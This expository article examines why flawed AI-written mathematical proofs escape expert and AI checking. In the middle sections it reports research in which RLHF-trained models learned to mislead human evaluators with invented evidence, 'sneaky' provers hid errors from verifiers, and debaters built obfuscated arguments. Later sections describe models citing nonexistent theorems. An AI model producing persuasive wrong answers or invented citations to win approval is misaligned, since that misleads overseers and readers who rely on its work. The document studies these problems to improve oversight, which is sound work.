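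Other mathematicians find that AI can also reduce the attention that checking a paper requires. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using it to check a few dozen published papers in areas that interested him. It flagged a mistake in five, and he confirmed all five himself. Some of these findings were counterexamples to published theorems. His experience bears on the argument DeMillo and Lipton later made. A claim that a lemma fails for n = 2 takes a few minutes to verify, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. He suggests that journals offer an AI check at submission and ask referees to examine any concrete objections.

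An AI checker works well for flaws that can be stated as a short objection. Heawood's map of 25 regions was such an objection, since anyone could follow Kempe's instructions on it and see them fail. When the checker raises no objection, the referee still has weeks of work to do and may be tempted to skip it. Castillo-Ramirez acknowledges that the papers his AI checker passed may still contain mistakes, and that he cannot say how many.

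DeMillo and Lipton also make the stronger claim that an argument nobody can read is not a proof, even if a computer has verified it. Some mathematicians doubt that machine proofs will stay unreadable. One quoted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) considers them badly written, not opaque, and expects this to be a "temporary annoyance". He worries more that the social structures that help mathematicians digest new work will be destroyed without an adequate replacement. In the same essay, Levent Doğan of Munich asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but remain unable to explain them.

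Better explanations would help readers understand correct proofs but might not help them reject flawed ones, since a clear account of a wrong argument can be convincing. Some leading mathematicians who use AI therefore keep checking separate from writing. Jiang and colleagues report that the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman uses AI to speed up routine work and checks its output independently. Martin Hairer, another Fields medallist, recommends trying to break an argument, tracing its sources and rewriting it in one's own words. These habits help mathematicians catch errors in their own papers, but nobody has time to apply them to hundreds of other people's manuscripts.

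### Why corrections undercount missed flaws

A flaw enters the public record only if somebody reads the passage closely, notices the problem, reports it and gets a correction published. Suppose that readers closely examine 30% of flawed papers, notice the flaw in half of those, and get half of what they notice corrected. Only 7.5% of flawed papers would then be corrected, so three published withdrawals would imply about 40 flawed papers. These percentages are invented, but with any realistic values, fewer flaws would be corrected than missed.

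Mistakes often go uncorrected in print even when experts know about them. Castillo-Ramirez's 2023 paper in *Semigroup Forum* has a mistake in the proof of Theorem 17, which his co-author pointed out to him months before ChatGPT found it independently. The theorem still seems to hold, but a reader who checked only published corrections might have thought the proof was sound. Castillo-Ramirez says journals rarely publish corrections, and he would like each paper to have a public record of reported mistakes.

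Errors can stay unrecorded in the most selective journals too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes an AI audit of the main theorems of 50 Annals papers. In seven papers, the audit found missing assumptions that made the theorem false as stated. Most of these assumptions were trivial, and the authors and referees may well have taken them for granted. The researchers came across the omissions while checking their own formal versions of the theorems.

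A low number of corrections can also mean that few people checked the work. OpenAI's release attracted intense interest, and the company publicly records its withdrawals, so comparing correction counts could make its papers look less reliable than work that hardly anyone has read.

Two independent searches of the same papers would give a better estimate of the number of flaws. If one search finds 20 flaws and the other finds 15, with 10 found by both, then the second search found half of the flaws that the first did. If it also found half of all flaws, there are about 30, of which 25 are known. This estimate would still be too low if both searches tended to miss the same flaws, as two AI checkers built on similar models might.

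## Studies of persuasive but wrong arguments

Most of the flaws described so far were accidental mistakes by a model that a reader missed. Flaws may be harder to catch when training has shaped the text to win approval. Developers train many models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to write answers with high predicted ratings. This rewards answers that look right to the raters, including wrong answers whose flaws they overlook. Researchers ran the main experiments on this problem in 2024, with models far weaker than today's.

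### Models trained on approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues had people judge answers that small language models wrote before and after RLHF. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 3,700 words and wrote an argument for its choice. In a programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, an average of 34.

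The 35 evaluators for the reading task were freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They could see the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own inputs. Evaluators in both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model had written an answer.

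The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, with a reward based either on people's ratings of arguments about similar passages or on the general preferences of chatbot users. The miss rate in the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Miss rate, before and after |
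|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. After the model was trained with the first reward, evaluators were wrong on 58.5% of the reading questions, more than the 50% expected from guessing. On average, they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and tested them a little more, so they had not become careless. In each case, at least 71% of evaluators made more errors after the model was trained, so the effect was not limited to a few gullible people.

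In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Its programs contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. The programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its error was easy to locate.

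Mathematicians also test claims on easy cases, as some of Weber's participants did. A model that learned from such readers could start writing false claims that hold in the easy cases.

The programming result is partly a product of the experiment's design. Wen and colleagues had no large set of human ratings for programs, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, after noticing that evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests. The reward therefore did not penalize the kinds of errors that evaluators tended to miss. But in the reading task, the rewards came from human judgments, and the miss rate rose even more, by about 24 points compared with 18 for programming.

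Whether training has this effect depends on the reward. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

The time limit probably increased the effect in the reading task. Reading the whole passage would take about a quarter of an hour, so evaluators with three minutes had to rely on the model's argument. The programming students could read the entire program, so they are the better comparison for someone checking a proof.

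### Models trained to be right, and to be checkable

A model's reasoning can become hard to check even when nobody rewards it for persuading people. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on grade-school maths problems and rewarded only correct final answers. The model began to write longer solutions that worked through each problem in several ways. Later its solutions became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimised ones.

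This seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues' finding that rewarding correctness misled people less. However, they measured how often people approved wrong answers, while the doubling also includes correct solutions that people rejected, perhaps because they could not follow the reasoning in time. Unreadable solutions may therefore cause false rejections more than missed errors.

Kirchner and colleagues then tried to keep solutions readable by training two models against each other in repeated rounds:

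1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A much larger model, the prover, learns to write solutions in two roles. In its "helpful" role it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In its "sneaky" role it earns reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
3. The prover's new solutions go into the verifier's training data, and the next round begins.

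Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. Its early solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones were mostly sound with a single flaw. One later solution calculates the cost of painting 1,150 square feet when a gallon of paint covers 400. It gives 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounds up to four gallons when three are enough. The final cost is therefore wrong, although every other step is correct.

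In the main human experiment, 75 people made nearly 16,000 judgments, with 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper. They judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the prover's training went on. By the end they were as accurate as they had been on the original model's solutions, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. Its problem-solving improved only about half as much as that of the model trained purely for correct answers, a shortfall Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

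People also became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on, but the evidence for this is weak. It comes from a pilot that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed. Ten people saw the solutions in order of training round over a month, so by the later rounds they had more practice but may also have been more tired. The pilot therefore cannot show how much of the drop in accuracy came from subtler errors.

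Their scoring also differs from proof grading. People had to judge the whole solution, but a solution counted as correct if its final answer was right. By that rule, Kempe's flawed proof of the four-colour theorem would count as correct, because the theorem is true. Anyone who rejected a solution with a right answer because its reasoning was faulty was marked wrong.

Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the legibility tax by having one model solve the problem and another write up the solution. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) develops this idea by leaving the solver unchanged and training a "translator" to turn its solution into a form that a weaker system can check. With proofs, a reader would also need to know whether the translation preserves the original argument. A translator might repair a gap, as can happen when someone formalises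 a proof, or it might make the gap harder to see with fluent prose.

### One adviser or two debaters

A referee usually sees only the author's case for a proof, whereas in a debate a second party has a reason to point out what is wrong. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared these arrangements using questions about science-fiction stories. The judges could not see the story, but they read arguments from models that could, and a tool marked which of the models' quotations were genuine.

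In the single-adviser setup, the experimenters assigned a model an answer to argue for, and that answer was wrong half the time. In a debate, two models argued for opposite answers. The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer.

| Judges | No help | One adviser | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The human judges did poorly when a single adviser argued for the wrong answer, most often because they failed to draw out the quotations that would have shown the answer was wrong. An opposing debater could supply those quotations without being asked.

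Khan and colleagues also made the arguments more persuasive by generating several drafts and keeping the one that a model predicted judges would like best. This made verdicts more accurate when judges heard a debate, but less accurate when they heard a single adviser argue one side, because the added persuasiveness helped wrong answers more than right ones. They tested this only with model judges, but the single-adviser result matches what Wen and colleagues found with people.

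Debate also gave the human judges a better sense of when they might be wrong. They were at least 75% confident in about two-thirds of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, by contrast, training the model led evaluators to approve more wrong answers with complete confidence.

Most of the benefit of debate may come from revealing hidden information. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested nine tasks, including maths, logic and science questions, with language models as the only judges. Judges were more accurate with two debaters than with one assigned adviser across these tasks. On questions where the judge had all the information that the debaters had, however, debate brought little or no improvement over letting the judge answer alone:

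| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters | Less accurate |

GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 are the most informative judges, since both were weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow their arguments. The results might improve if judges had practice. Kenton and colleagues suspect that models are poorly prepared to judge debates because developers train them mainly to answer questions directly.

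In other cases, the adviser argued for the answer it believed, as a model does when it submits a proof. On questions with no hidden information, the adviser was right 84% of the time, and the judges were about equally likely to be convinced whether it was right or wrong. Approval from such a judge is worthless as evidence, because about 84% of the approved answers would be correct, the same share as before judging. When a second debater opposed the chosen answer, judges caught far more of the wrong answers but also rejected somewhat more of the right ones.

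### How the judges differ from specialists

These experiments give good reason to think that text written to win approval is harder to judge, but their miss rates do not apply to mathematicians, because none of the judges was a specialist reading a proof. Most were not experts in the subject, and most of the tasks did not involve proofs.

The judges in Khan and colleagues' study are the least like specialists, because the answer was in a story they were not allowed to read and they could not have worked it out by thinking harder. A proof is meant to contain everything the reader needs, so a mathematician who doubts a step can try to derive it or look for a counterexample.

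Specialists are in a similar position to the judges in these studies when a proof relies on outside sources. A referee who doesn't look up a cited paper has to trust the model's account of the result, and a confident false citation may persuade that referee much as an invented statistic persuaded Wen and colleagues' evaluators. Looking up the paper is a similar remedy to the tool that confirmed quotations in Khan and colleagues' study, where model judges became less accurate without it.

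Kenton and colleagues' maths and logic tasks are closer to refereeing a proof by a very strong model, because the judge could see everything but was worse at reasoning. However, their judges were models choosing between two answers. Wen and colleagues' programming students are the closest human comparison. They had relevant training, saw the whole program and could test it, yet they still approved 47.9% of the wrong programs written by the model after RLHF. But the students had ten minutes each, and Wen and colleagues did not test more skilled evaluators.

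Skill clearly matters, since every mathematician who read Weber's false proof about primes rejected it. But that proof was short, and its author had only one attempt to fool anyone. A model in training can make thousands of attempts and learn from each result. The later discussion of how expert graders' verdicts are used in training covers how this process affects the graders.

A direct test would train two copies of one model, one on specialists' approval and the other on formally checked correctness. Specialists would then judge flawed proofs of the same theorems by both copies, with enough time to read them properly. If they missed more flaws in the first copy's proofs, that would show that training on approval makes flaws harder for experts to catch too.

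### Flaws that nobody can locate

In the studies so far, the judges could in principle have found the flaw with more time or knowledge. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes arguments in which even an honest opponent who knows that the conclusion is false cannot find the mistake. When people debated physics questions, the dishonest side could often build a long argument in which almost every step was true and neither debater knew which step was false. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated argument problem.

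A small example is the false claim that 8,051 is a prime number. If it were not prime, it would have a factor between 2 and 89, since 90² is already larger than 8,051. Someone can therefore defend the claim with four statements:

1. No number from 2 to 22 divides 8,051.
2. No number from 23 to 44 divides 8,051.
3. No number from 45 to 66 divides 8,051.
4. No number from 67 to 89 divides 8,051.

If all four statements were true, 8,051 would be prime. An opponent can show that it is not prime without finding a factor. For any odd prime p, dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by p leaves a remainder of 1, and 8,051 fails this test. The opponent then knows that one of the statements is false, but not which one.

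A few minutes of division is enough to factor a number this small. Since 8,051 = 83 × 97, the fourth statement is the false one. Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Computers can quickly confirm that it is not prime, but no one has published its factors. If a dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 has no factor below some chosen number and none above it, the honest debater knows that one claim is wrong but cannot say which.

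Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would succeed, because the honest debater could explain why factors are hard to find. They were more worried about their physics debates, where honest and dishonest arguments looked alike. In their general recipe for a dishonest argument, the debater picks a statement that would probably be true if the desired answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater claims that the statement is true and supports the answer, then does the same with more statements. If the answer is wrong and the statements are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand. The argument very likely contains a false statement, but the debater doesn't know where it is and so can't reveal it.

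A model could produce such a proof without intending to deceive. If it tries to prove a false theorem and every step it writes is plausible, at least one step must still be wrong. If a proof has 300 steps and each independently has a 99.5% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct is about 22%. If exactly one of the 300 steps is false, a reader who checks 30 of them at random has a 10% chance of finding it.

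Mathematical referees have two advantages over Barnes and Christiano's judges. They know which steps are likely to be hard, so they can concentrate on those. They can also reject a proof they cannot follow, since it is the author's job to convince them. But some of the honest arguments in the physics debates were also long and fragile, so referees who reject whatever they cannot follow will also reject some correct proofs.

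### The prover-estimator reply

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) propose debate rules under which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One model, the prover, makes a claim and splits it into smaller ones. Another model, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true. The prover then chooses one of these claims and bets that the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The prover splits the chosen claim again in the next round, and in the last round a human settles the bet.

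In the example of 8,051, suppose that the estimator knows that exactly one of the four statements is false but has no idea which. It gives each statement a 75% chance of being true. If the prover doesn't know either, it can only pick a statement at random and bet that 75% is too low. Three times in four the statement is true and the prover gains 0.25. Once in four it is false and the prover loses 0.75. The average gain is

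(3/4)(0.25) − (1/4)(0.75) = 0.

The prover also earns an opening reward that depends on how well its main claim agrees with the estimator's first estimate. Here that estimate already gives 8,051 almost no chance of being prime, so the prover gets almost no reward. Under the older rules, the estimator would have had to pick the false statement, and it would have succeeded only one time in four.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with computing power comparable to a dishonest prover's can avoid losing to it on average. To show that an honest prover can win with a correct argument, they assume that the prover can answer every smaller claim in the argument correctly and that the argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the smaller claims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

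Their example of a stable argument is a review of drug trials in which two-thirds of the studies find that a drug works. Even if a sixth of the studies are worthless, the majority finding doesn't change. Proofs are usually much less stable because one false step can invalidate the whole proof. If a proof has 300 necessary steps and a reader has a doubt of 0.1% about each, the total doubt can reach 30%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give mathematical proofs as an example of arguments that depend precisely on each part. They suggest that debaters might have to supply formal proofs of mathematical claims and use the new rules for everything else.

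Without stability, the rules still protect against false acceptance, but a correct proof may lose. The protection holds only on average over many questions, so it does not certify any single proof. It also depends on the human judgments in the last round, so if experts consistently misjudge a certain kind of step, models trained under these rules can learn the same mistake.

The proposal is so far a mathematical result, with no experiments on people or models. An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem, which three of the authors found and corrected. The error came from defining stability with conditional probabilities, and the corrected version uses the overall probability of each claim instead. A reader who only checked that each line followed from the one before might not have questioned the definition.

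## Which kinds of flaws experts miss

Readers need different checks to notice different flaws. Redoing a calculation can reveal a wrong sign, but not that a cited paper lacks the theorem a proof relies on. The evidence that experts miss flaws also varies by kind. Experts have demonstrably missed some kinds, while for others the only known cases are ones that specialists caught. For a few, there is only a reasonable suspicion that experts miss them.

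| Flaw | What the reader must do | Evidence about experts |
|---|---|---|
| A cited result is missing, or weaker than stated | Open the source | Specialists caught it |
| A plausible "fact" has no proof anywhere | Know the literature | Specialists caught it |
| A lemma is false | Look for a counterexample | Missed for decades in Baker's proof, caught in First Proof |
| A rule does not apply in the case at hand | Check the rule's conditions | Specialists caught it, AI graders did not |
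| Sound pieces do not fit together | Check the pieces against each other | Missed in Kempe's proof and in one by Aletheia |
| A sign or constant is wrong | Redo the calculation | Missed before publication |
| The proof answers a different question | Reread the question | Specialists caught it |
| A step assumes what it should prove | Trace what each claim depends on | Caught in short proofs, suspected in long ones |
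| A case is missing | List the cases independently | Suspected |
| Quantifiers are swapped | Track what each symbol depends on | Suspected |

The First Proof cases from the second batch are all flaws that referees caught, so they don't show how often experts miss such flaws. They do show what flawed model proofs look like and how much a reader had to know to reject them. Barkallah and colleagues turned the referees' reports into a test set of 24 errors in 16 proofs, which has the same limitation.

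### Results that the literature does not contain

Problem 4 of the second batch concerns maps from one four-dimensional box onto another that do not enlarge the area of any surface inside the first box. The task was to prove that such a map can exist only if the side lengths of the two boxes meet certain conditions. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro presented a "Quoted Theorem" that was essentially the statement it had to prove, then trivially deduced the result from it. It attributed the theorem to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem, but the paper contains no such statement.

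All three referees noticed the false citation to Guth. Catching this kind of flaw takes no special skill, but a referee needs a copy of the cited paper and a reason to check it. These referees had a reason, because a problem whose answer Guth had already published would not have been on the list. A journal referee has no such reason when a model attributes a minor lemma to an obscure paper.

ChatGPT's answer to Problem 5 cites a theorem that exists but is weaker than the proof needs. The problem describes a string, fixed at both ends, that moves under random noise and gets an extra push wherever its height is zero. It asks whether the string can have more than one invariant distribution, which is a probability distribution over the string's shapes that stays the same as time passes. The theorem is about how the string's later shapes are distributed. According to the referee whom Abouzaid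 and colleagues quote, it holds for almost every starting shape, but ChatGPT applied it to every starting shape.

"Almost every" means that the exceptions have probability zero under the given invariant distribution. Such exceptions are often harmless, but here a second invariant distribution could consist entirely of them. For example, if a lamp is stuck either on or off, "always on" is an invariant distribution under which the starting state "off" has probability zero. A theorem about almost every starting state then covers only "on" and gives no information about "always off", which is a second invariant distribution.

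All three referees caught this error too. ChatGPT had described the property as the "key point" of its argument, which may have shown them where to look. Someone outside the field could recognise the theorem's name and remember roughly what it establishes without noticing the missing "almost".

ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 8 relied on a claim that is probably true but that it did not prove. The problem is about matroids, which specify which sets of vectors are independent but not the vectors themselves. ProofCouncil gave a formula and asserted, as a known fact, that it describes a nested family of matroids. It cited two papers, but one proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees knew that the general claim is not in the literature, and agreed that proving it would take substantial work.

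When a proof states a true claim without proving it, a reader cannot find a counterexample, and one who already believes the claim has little reason to ask for a proof. Such gaps may therefore be among the flaws that non-specialists miss most easily, although nobody has tested this.

### False lemmas and misapplied rules

Problem 3 is about biased coins that each land heads with probability p. Each coin has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The task is to find the values of p for which the coins that land heads have a total weight of at least p, with probability at least p. With one coin, this holds for every p. With two equally weighted coins and p = 0.6, both must land heads, which happens only 36% of the time, so the condition fails.

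The UCLA system's answer correctly ruled out every p above 1/3 except 1/2 and 1. For the remaining values, it relied on a false comparison theorem, and the referees constructed an explicit counterexample. ChatGPT's answer used a similar lemma. The referees pointed out that even a weakened version of that lemma would imply a form of Csóka's conjecture, an open problem, so they could reject the step without knowing whether the weakened version was true.

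A counterexample disproves a lemma, but a reader has to doubt the lemma before looking for one. Specialists have good reason to doubt a lemma that would settle an open conjecture. Baker's false assumption about complex functions seemed more ordinary, and it stood for about half a century.

One of Aletheia's two answers to Problem 7 in First Proof's first batch misapplied a rule about the Euler characteristic that is true in the most familiar cases. For a solid with flat faces, the Euler characteristic is the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces, so for a cube it is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The rule is that if one shape covers another twice, its Euler characteristic is double the other's, because each corner, edge and face of the covered shape has two copies in the covering shape.

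If one shape covers another twice, its Euler characteristic is double the other's, provided both have finitely many pieces. The pieces of an infinite shape can't be counted this way, so mathematicians use a more abstract definition, and the rule can fail. For example, the infinite-dimensional sphere covers infinite-dimensional projective space twice, but both have a rational Euler characteristic of 1.

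Aletheia's answer was a proof by contradiction, which *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* breaks down step by step. Aletheia calculated a number L in two ways for an infinite shape X that covers a shape Y twice:

1. A correct argument gives L = 1 or L = −1.
2. Another correct argument gives χ(Y) = ½(χ(X) + L), where χ is a version of the Euler characteristic.
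3. The doubling rule gives χ(X) = 2χ(Y).
4. Substituting this into the equation for χ(Y) gives L = 0, which contradicts the first step.

The flaw is in the third step. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that the rule needs finiteness conditions that Aletheia had not established. Aletheia listed technical conditions when it introduced the rule, which made the step look careful, but those conditions were not sufficient. An impossible value for L would normally alert a reader to a mistake, but it is the goal of a proof by contradiction, so the flaw was even harder to notice.

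Three AI grading set-ups repeatedly accepted this proof, but human experts did not miss the flaw. Feng and colleagues were confident that the answer was wrong before the official solutions came out. Their mistake was about Aletheia's other answer to the same problem, which they guessed was also wrong but later found to be correct.

### Sound pieces that do not fit together

The clearest example of experts passing an inadequate AI proof is Aletheia's first answer to Problem 8 in the same batch. The problem is whether a certain kind of surface made of flat pieces can be smoothed while keeping a geometric property. All three experts judged the answer correct after a quick appraisal. One of them or a colleague then examined it more closely and found it "sketchy in some important places", with gaps that were arguably errors. Feng and colleagues changed the verdict to "inadequate".

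The weak point was joining the separate smoothings. Smoothing the surface near each corner is manageable, but the smoothings also have to agree along the edges between corners. A Möbius strip shows how such agreement can fail. Any small patch of the strip can have one red side and one blue side, but the colours cannot match all the way around because the whole strip has only one side.

Aletheia's second answer to Problem 8 had the same weak point. Three outside specialists judged it correct, but a mathematician at Google had reservations, so the team gathered more opinions. Five of seven experts accepted the answer and two considered it incomplete. Feng and colleagues concluded that the experts agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about how much detail a publishable proof needs. Some of the experts who accepted the answer had therefore seen the gap and thought it repairable. The reversal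 on the first answer is better evidence that experts missed a flaw, but those experts were reading quickly.

Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem failed in a similar way, because each colour swap was valid on its own but the swaps could interfere with each other. A reader who checks each step separately can miss this kind of error.

A proof can also use a lemma in a stronger form than the one it proved. Barkallah and colleagues describe a solution to a 2024 olympiad problem that first shows that a set S cannot contain both a number d and its negative −d. A later lemma uses this result as if it showed that all nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. An AI checker found the error when it was given the exact wording of the earlier lemma. A human reader who relies on memory might miss it, but no one has measured how often that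 happens.

### Signs, missing cases and changed questions

A wrong sign in a long calculation usually leaves the surrounding prose unchanged, so a reader has to redo the calculation to find it. The sign error behind OpenAI's three withdrawn manuscripts got through whatever checks the company made before release, but it is unclear whether any expert had worked through the line containing it.

Referees can quickly find some calculation errors by checking how quantities scale. The first page of the answer to Problem 4 by Momus, the Princeton system, contained two false inequalities. A referee imagined enlarging both boxes by a factor of c. This multiplies the left sides by c⁴ and the right sides by c⁵, so neither inequality can hold at every size. This test often misses a flipped sign, because the sign does not affect how a quantity scales.

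A missing case is hard to notice because there is no faulty sentence to find. The reader has to list the cases independently and compare. In QEDBench, Gonzalez and colleagues gave models a theorem about minimum spanning trees, which link all the points in a network with the lowest total weight. One direction of the theorem was false, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 "proved" it anyway. An expert gave the proof a zero and wrote that it either contained made-up facts or did not cover every case. The expert did not need to decide which, because any proof of a false statement must contain an error. Graders can't rely on this when the theorem is true or its truth is unknown.

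Experts easily spot circular reasoning in a short proof. All 20 mathematicians in the experiments by Weber and by Inglis and Alcock rejected both short arguments that assumed their conclusion. In a longer proof, a cited theorem can introduce the circularity. In Problem 2, which asks for the smallest possible proportions of a certain kind of folded strip, Momus relied on a published theorem that was essentially the statement to be proved. The theorem also did not apply, because it requires maps that preserve lengths, and the maps in the problem do not preserve them. Both referees rejected the answer.

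A model can also write a correct proof of a different statement from the one it was given. The UCLA system proved a weaker theorem than the one in Problem 4. Aletheia interpreted "slice filtration" in an outdated sense in one of its answers to Problem 5 of the first batch, and reviewers did not check the mathematics further. In Problem 10 of the second batch, Momus invented a definition of the central concept and cited a paper that predates the general definition.

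Nie and colleagues instruct their AI checker to quote the exact text it objects to, except that it can write "whole solution" if the answer addresses the wrong task. A grader who checks such an answer line by line may find nothing wrong, because every line can be correct.

Small changes of convention can make a true statement false. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) gives the example of Fermat's last theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in natural numbers when n is greater than 2. If the natural numbers include 0, then 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ is a solution. A formal proof that the theorem is false under this convention would pass a computer check.

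### A false proof with swapped quantifiers

A quantifier is a phrase such as "for every" or "there is", and changing the order of two quantifiers can change what a statement means. "Every house has a key that opens it" does not mean that there is one key that opens every house. Here is a false proof with this mistake.

**Claim.** Suppose a table has infinitely many rows and columns, and in every row the numbers are between 0 and 1 and tend to 0 from left to right. Then the numbers on the diagonal also tend to 0.

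**Proof.**

1. Let ε be any positive number. We need to show that the diagonal entries are eventually all smaller than ε.
2. Consider any row. Since its entries tend to 0, there is a column N after which they are all smaller than ε.
3. Let n be any number greater than N. The diagonal entry in row n is also in column n, which comes after column N.
4. That entry is therefore smaller than ε. Since ε could be any positive number, the diagonal entries tend to 0.

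The claim is false. A counterexample is the infinite array with 1s on the diagonal and everywhere to its left, and 0s everywhere to its right. The nth row starts with n ones and is zero after that, so every row tends to 0, but every diagonal entry is 1.

Step 2 finds a column N for each row, but step 4 mistakenly uses the same N for all of them. If step 2 had called the column N(m) for row m, step 4 would have needed n to be greater than N(n), which nothing in the proof guarantees.

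A reader can easily miss this in a normal reading. Steps 2 and 3 are both true, and proofs in analysis often choose an N and then take n greater than N. The argument would work if only finitely many rows mattered, since the largest of their N's would work for all of them. A quick example also supports the claim. If the entry in row m and column n is 1/(m + n), each row tends to 0 and so does the diagonal.

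Most mathematicians would catch the mistake here, since it is well known and the proof is only a few lines long. It would be harder to catch if N appeared in a lemma on page 3 and the proof used it on page 20, after the reader had forgotten which row it came from. QEDBench's example of a proof that confuses pointwise with uniform convergence has the same structure.

### Where model proofs put their detail

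Human authors often explain most where they had the most trouble, so the length of a passage gives readers a rough idea of its difficulty. The models in First Proof's second batch tended to do the opposite. In its answer to Problem 8, ChatGPT explained easy material at length and then covered the crucial step in one vague paragraph, where it appealed to "standard arguments" and cited important works in the field that are irrelevant to the claim. In its answer to Problem 10, it cited a paper for the main technical result without explaining how to apply it. One referee wrote that applying the result is "by no means obvious or routine".

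This distribution of detail can hide a flaw because each correct step makes the reader a little more confident in the next. After several pages of careful, correct argument, a short appeal to a standard result may seem routine.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, sort model failures into four types: inventing a citation, asserting an essential claim without proof, changing the problem without saying so, and leaving local steps unconnected. They based these types on the First Proof organisers' comments about early model attempts, then examined eight new proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash. They confirmed no invented citations but found at least one unproved essential claim in every proof. In one, Gemini called the equivalence of two probability distributions from physics "a fundamental result in constructive field theory", but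 the two are not equivalent in three dimensions, the case the problem was about.

They also used a program to find sentences in the proofs containing phrases such as "well-known" and "clearly", and had an AI judge assess each one. This method identified unsupported claims in only four of the eight proofs. The other four had no such phrase at the relevant point, and in several of them Gemini had used a real theorem or technique where it does not apply. A reader who looks closely only when a proof calls something obvious would miss these flaws.

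The four types are a useful checklist, but there is little evidence of how common they are. That evidence comes from eight proofs on three problems, all by an older model, and a single reader decided which claims were unproved. All eight answers were wrong, and nobody tested whether an expert would have accepted them. Newer systems may make these errors at different rates. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* notes that three of the five systems in First Proof's third batch could search the web. Search can help a model avoid inventing a paper, but the model can still misapply a real theorem.

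### The "smell" of a wrong proof

Klowden and Tao argue that experienced mathematicians judge a proof partly by its "smell", an impression they form before checking individual steps. People with poor mathematical intuition tend to write proofs with enough superficial problems to arouse suspicion. A good proof makes clear which parts are routine, which are new and how the author overcame the main difficulty. If the strategy makes sense, a local mistake such as a wrong sign is more likely to be fixable. Klowden and Tao add that referees increasingly rely on such impressions because many papers are now too long to check line by line.

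Polished AI text weakens this method. Suppose that half of all submitted proofs are flawed, and that 60% of flawed proofs but only 10% of sound ones have visible signs of carelessness. About 31% of the proofs without such signs are then flawed. If models polish their writing until only 10% of flawed proofs show these signs, the figure rises to 50%, the same as for all submitted proofs, so the absence of signs no longer helps the reader judge whether a proof is sound.

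Correct model proofs can also seem strange to readers used to human ones. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. About 40% of the models' citations were to definitions, postulates and other basic principles, compared with 13% in the standard human text. For the same proposition, the AI proofs' citations were much closer to each other than to the human proof's. The study's AI judge detected no errors in the two newest models' proofs, so unfamiliar proofs can be sound, and readers who treat unfamiliarity as a warning sign may reject correct ones.

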